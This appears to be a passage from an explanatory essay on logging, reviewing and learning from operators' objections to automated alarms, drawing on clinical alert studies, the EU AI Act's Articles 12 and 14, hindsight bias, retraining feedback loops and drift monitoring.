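Noori and colleagues also used the log to find a fault that nobody at the bedside could have seen. As a patient's last laboratory test aged from under 2 hours to over 22, the model's average risk estimate fell from 0.18 to 0.01. The estimate fell even in patients whose condition worsened within the next eight hours. A doctor would have found the low number reassuring, but it reflected old data. The researchers could find this fault only because the log included the age of each test.

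Storage limits how much data can be kept. That unit had 212 patients and produced 223,840 records in 114 days. Noori and colleagues suggest saving full detail during trials and after major updates, and otherwise only for a sample or for risky cases. A system that saved detail only after an alarm would have nothing to replay when an operator objected that an alarm was missing, so it should also save some randomly chosen periods without alarms.

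### How little the operator should have to type

The operator should only have to supply the objection. A console could keep a rolling recording of the last minute, and a "dispute" button could save that recording along with the other items in the table. The operator would then say one sentence into a microphone.

Asking people for more explanation can produce worse information. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million medication alerts that staff at two Saudi hospitals had dismissed. The software prompted staff to choose a reason from a menu and then type an explanation. They chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of the alerts and "physician approved override", which gives no reason either, for another 43%. They typed anything for less than 0.5% of the alerts,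 and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

More specific choices may help. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a blood-pressure alert that offered reasons such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". Doctors left 98 comments over 1,243 alerts, and some disagreed with the advice. But the menu may not be why these doctors responded differently from the Saudi staff, who faced far more alerts.

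A few honest comments can be enough to find a fault. At one American hospital group, a student reading the reasons given for dismissing alerts came across five broken alerts by chance, according to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then searched systematically in *Cranky comments* (2018). They concluded that even a hospital with few resources could find broken alerts by searching the comments for irritated words, and recommended reading every comment regularly if possible.

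### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires part of such a record for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must automatically log events throughout their lifetime so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is running and disregard, override or reverse its output. It also covers making them aware of automation bias.

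Neither article requires a log of the operator's doubts. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The text of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires those logs to include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result, but not what those people disagreed about.

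*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12 without showing that the oversight in Article 14 was possible. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes that logs also record changes of authority, oversight checks, attempts to correct misunderstandings and who made the final decision. These additions would capture most of an objection and its answer, but they reflect the researchers' interpretation, not an official standard.

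Identifying the person who objected can be difficult too. A company described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) built a logging system partly to meet Article 12, but the system recorded which organisation used the software, not which person. Adding names would have meant changing the login system and might have conflicted with data privacy.

The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, according to *ComplianceAtlas* (2026). The reported doubt about the Minab school was more than six years old at the time of the strike. A log that includes an unanswered objection should be kept at least until someone answers the objection.

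These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) gives the new dates:

- *2 December 2027* for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some in law enforcement and critical infrastructure.
- *2 August 2028* for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, listed in Annex I.

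Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act would not cover a warship's radar software or a military targeting system. Many systems that detect computer break-ins probably fall outside the high-risk rules too, because components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, according to the Act's introductory text. A navy or a security centre can still follow the rules voluntarily, but would have to add its own provision for recording operators' objections.

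### Reviewing an objection fairly

People who know how an event ended tend to think the ending was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of past events and told some of them an outcome. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They also thought the facts that pointed towards it were more relevant.

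Knowing the outcome also affects how experts judge each other. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases. When the researchers changed only the patient's injury, from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. Reviewers could likewise judge an operator's remark that "it's on the landing path" to be decisive if an aircraft was lost but careless if a ship was damaged.

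A reviewer should assess separately whether the objection was correct and whether it was reasonable given what the operator knew. Engineers need the first assessment to label the data, but only the second is a fair basis for judging the operator.

Noori and colleagues describe a tetanus patient in Vietnam whose clinicians dismissed or doubted five alerts. The researchers later counted those alerts as valid because they came less than six hours before the illness reached its most severe stage. They counted 20 earlier alerts as false. The patient's average heart rate was higher during the valid alerts than during the false ones, but that does not show that a clinician could have told them apart at the time.

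Reviewers can use the replay record to see the data up to the moment of decision and write down what they would have done before they learn what happened. They need a mix of cases that ended well and cases that ended badly, or they will guess that every case was a disaster. This method won't work for a famous incident because every reviewer already knows how it ended.

The choice of cases can mislead reviewers as much as hindsight. Suppose crews raise 100 objections in a year (the numbers are invented):

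| Decision | Correct objections | Wrong objections |
|---|---|---|
| Decider overrode it | 10 | 40 |
| Decider accepted it | 20 | 30 |

If investigators study only harmless aircraft that the crew attacked despite an objection, all 10 objections they see will be correct, even though only 20% of overridden objections and 30% of all objections were correct. A real threat could have got through in the 30 cases where deciders wrongly accepted an objection, so reviewers have to sample those too. They should also sample alarms to which nobody objected, to find errors that the whole crew missed.

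It also helps to sample each type of alarm separately. Two pharmacists working with Alsaidan and colleagues judged 307 dismissed alerts and found that staff had been right to dismiss 79% of them, but only 43% of those about a new drug allergy. They found this difference because they had picked a few dozen alerts of most types. Allergy alerts were so rare that a simple random sample of 307 would have contained about one. They sampled only dismissed alerts, so their results do not show how often staff accepted a bad alert.

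When people follow a model's advice, they sometimes never learn whether it was right. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates software that advises doctors to skip a laboratory test. If they skip it, there is no result to compare with the prediction. The study corrects its performance estimate by giving more weight to a random selection of cases. Similarly, a security centre could fully investigate a random one in 20 of the alarms its analysts dismiss, and count each attack it finds as 20. If analysts dismiss 981 alarms a day, including one real attack, the centre would find an attack about every 20 days.

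An organisation can protect operators who object by keeping review results out of performance reports and replacing names with codes. A separate office can hold the key linking codes to names in case someone needs more training. The organisation should count wrong objections by type of alarm before looking at individuals. If many people wrongly doubt the same kind of alarm, the display may be confusing them.

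### How retraining can erase an objection

Suppose operators dispute 80 alarms, 60 of which are false. The decider overrides all 80 objections, and the crew acts on each alarm. A clerk later labels every case "threat" because the crew took action. The next version of the model is then trained on 60 wrong labels, even though operators had correctly disputed those alarms.

The model will learn from the clerk's labels that cases like these are threats 100% of the time, instead of the correct 25%, so it will raise the same false alarms with more confidence. Its record will also look better than before, with 80 of 80 alarms marked correct instead of 20.

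In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this process with data from about 31,000 intensive care stays. Their models predicted which patients would die. Whenever a model wrongly predicted a death, the researchers assumed that doctors believed it, and changed the data to show that the patient had died. They then updated the model with the altered data and repeated these steps.

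The false-alarm rate started at 20% and kept rising, although the researchers reset the threshold after each update to keep it at 20%. The reset failed because it relied on the same false labels. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, barely changed because it measures how well a model ranks real cases above harmless ones, and that ranking stayed much the same while more harmless cases crossed the threshold. In one comparison, a model not updated since 1997 outperformed one that the researchers updated every year with altered labels.

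False alarms rose more slowly when the simulated doctors followed the model only some of the time. Training on all the data, including the original cases, was also safer than training on only the latest year, which is otherwise a sensible way to keep up with change.

Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. Hospitals seldom record a living patient as dead, so the effect should be weaker where someone can check the outcome. It could be stronger for a destroyed aircraft that nobody ever identifies.

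A correct threat prediction can also be recorded as a mistake. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, point out that a prediction can change the outcome by prompting people to act. If a ship's warning makes an attacker turn away, a clerk may label the aircraft "harmless", and the model will learn to ignore the next attacker.

### Labels that keep the doubt

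The simplest remedy is a third label, "unresolved", for any disputed case without independent evidence of what the object was. Engineers leave these cases out of training until someone finds that evidence. Every other label should state its source, such as "wreckage identified" or "pilot landed". "Crew fired" should never count as a source.

The simulation partly supports leaving cases out. Adam and colleagues tried several ways of removing suspect data, and dropping every new case the model had flagged worked best. But this also discards the real threats the model found, and disputed cases are often the difficult ones it most needs to learn from. If an organisation leaves them unresolved for years, its detector will never improve on them, so the organisation has to pay someone to settle at least a sample.

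Majority voting can also erase a correct objection. Engineers often ask several people to label each case and keep only the most popular answer. This works if most people are usually right. But if five labellers each have an independent 60% chance of missing an unusual threat, the majority will miss it 68% of the time, which is worse than using one labeller. When the majority misses the threat, any correct minority answers are lost from the data.

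*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied this kind of problem in a real labelling operation. When real cases were rare, the labellers' bias carried over into the combined labels. Asking labellers for a probability instead of a yes or no improved the combined labels, and correcting those labels for the bias made models trained on them better at detecting rare events.

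A model can also learn to predict disagreement. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran trained models to predict each labeller's answer separately. These models did as well as or better than models trained on the majority's answer, and they could indicate where people were likely to disagree. The tasks involved judging hate speech and emotion in text, where there may be no single right answer. But an aircraft is either hostile or not, so predicted disagreement about it should prompt a check and not be the final answer.

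### Letting the model pass a case to a person

In learning to defer, engineers train a model to decide which cases to leave to a person. The model compares its own chance of error with the person's, and passes on the case if:

model's chance of error > person's chance of error + cost of the person's time

Suppose an analyst is wrong 16% of the time, and asking the analyst is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of error by more than 5 percentage points. The model should refer a snowy image to the analyst if it would get that image wrong 30% of the time, but should handle a clear image itself if it would get that one wrong 18% of the time.

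Ndichu and colleagues report that a 2025 method for security alerts reduced the number passed to analysts by 37%. However, the researchers simulated the analysts' feedback and did not disclose details of the methods they used for comparison, so it is too early to expect the same reduction in a working centre.

Learning to defer also depends on accurate records. The operators were right in 60 of the 80 disputed alarms, but the clerk's labels mark them wrong in all 80. A model trained on those labels would learn not to consult operators on exactly the cases where they did better than the model. Adam and colleagues note that the method finds cases the model may get wrong in either direction, so it does not pick out the false alarms that damage future labels. Because the model selects which cases to pass on, operators still need a way to object to its decisions in the cases it keeps.

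### The objection rate as a warning

A sudden rise in objections can reveal drift before anyone has reviewed a single case. Suppose a detector raises 500 alerts a week and operators normally dispute 2% of them. The expected number is 10, and the usual random variation around it is:

standard deviation = √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 3.1

A common rule is to investigate anything more than three standard deviations above normal. Here the limit is 10 + 3 × 3.1, or about 19, so 20 or more objections should start an investigation. If nothing has changed and operators object independently, this will happen by chance about once in six years. Their objections would not be independent if, for example, one rumour led the whole watch to object.

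The rule is slow to detect small changes. If the rate rises from 2% to 3%, a typical week brings 15 objections, and the count takes about eight weeks to pass the limit. A running total is faster. Each week, the reviewer subtracts 12.5 from the number of objections and adds the result to the total, resetting it to zero if it falls below zero. With a limit of 10, the running total detects the same rise in about five weeks, with false alarms roughly as rare as before.

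Hospitals use a similar approach to find faulty alerts. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) looked for alerts whose dismissals had at least doubled or halved. Dismissals of one alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023. Technicians found no error in the software, but the hospital had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time, and the alert's rules had not changed.

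A detector can be failing even when the rate is steady. At the same hospital group, eight alerts with stable trends accounted for about 40% of all dismissals, and staff dismissed them about 95% of the time on average. A chart used only to detect changes would not flag them.

The measure also fails if operators dispute a smaller share of the wrong alerts. If 4% of 500 alerts are wrong and operators dispute half of those, there are 10 objections. If the error rate doubles to 8% but tired operators dispute only a quarter of the wrong alerts, there are still 10, so the chart does not show that the detector has got worse.

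A week with no objections is easier to notice. At the normal rate, it would happen by chance about once in 25,000 weeks, so a supervisor should investigate it at least as urgently as a week with 20. To catch a gradual decline, the organisation can plant a few known errors among the alerts each week and measure what share of them operators dispute. If that share falls from half to a quarter, the organisation can no longer compare the objection rate with the old norm.
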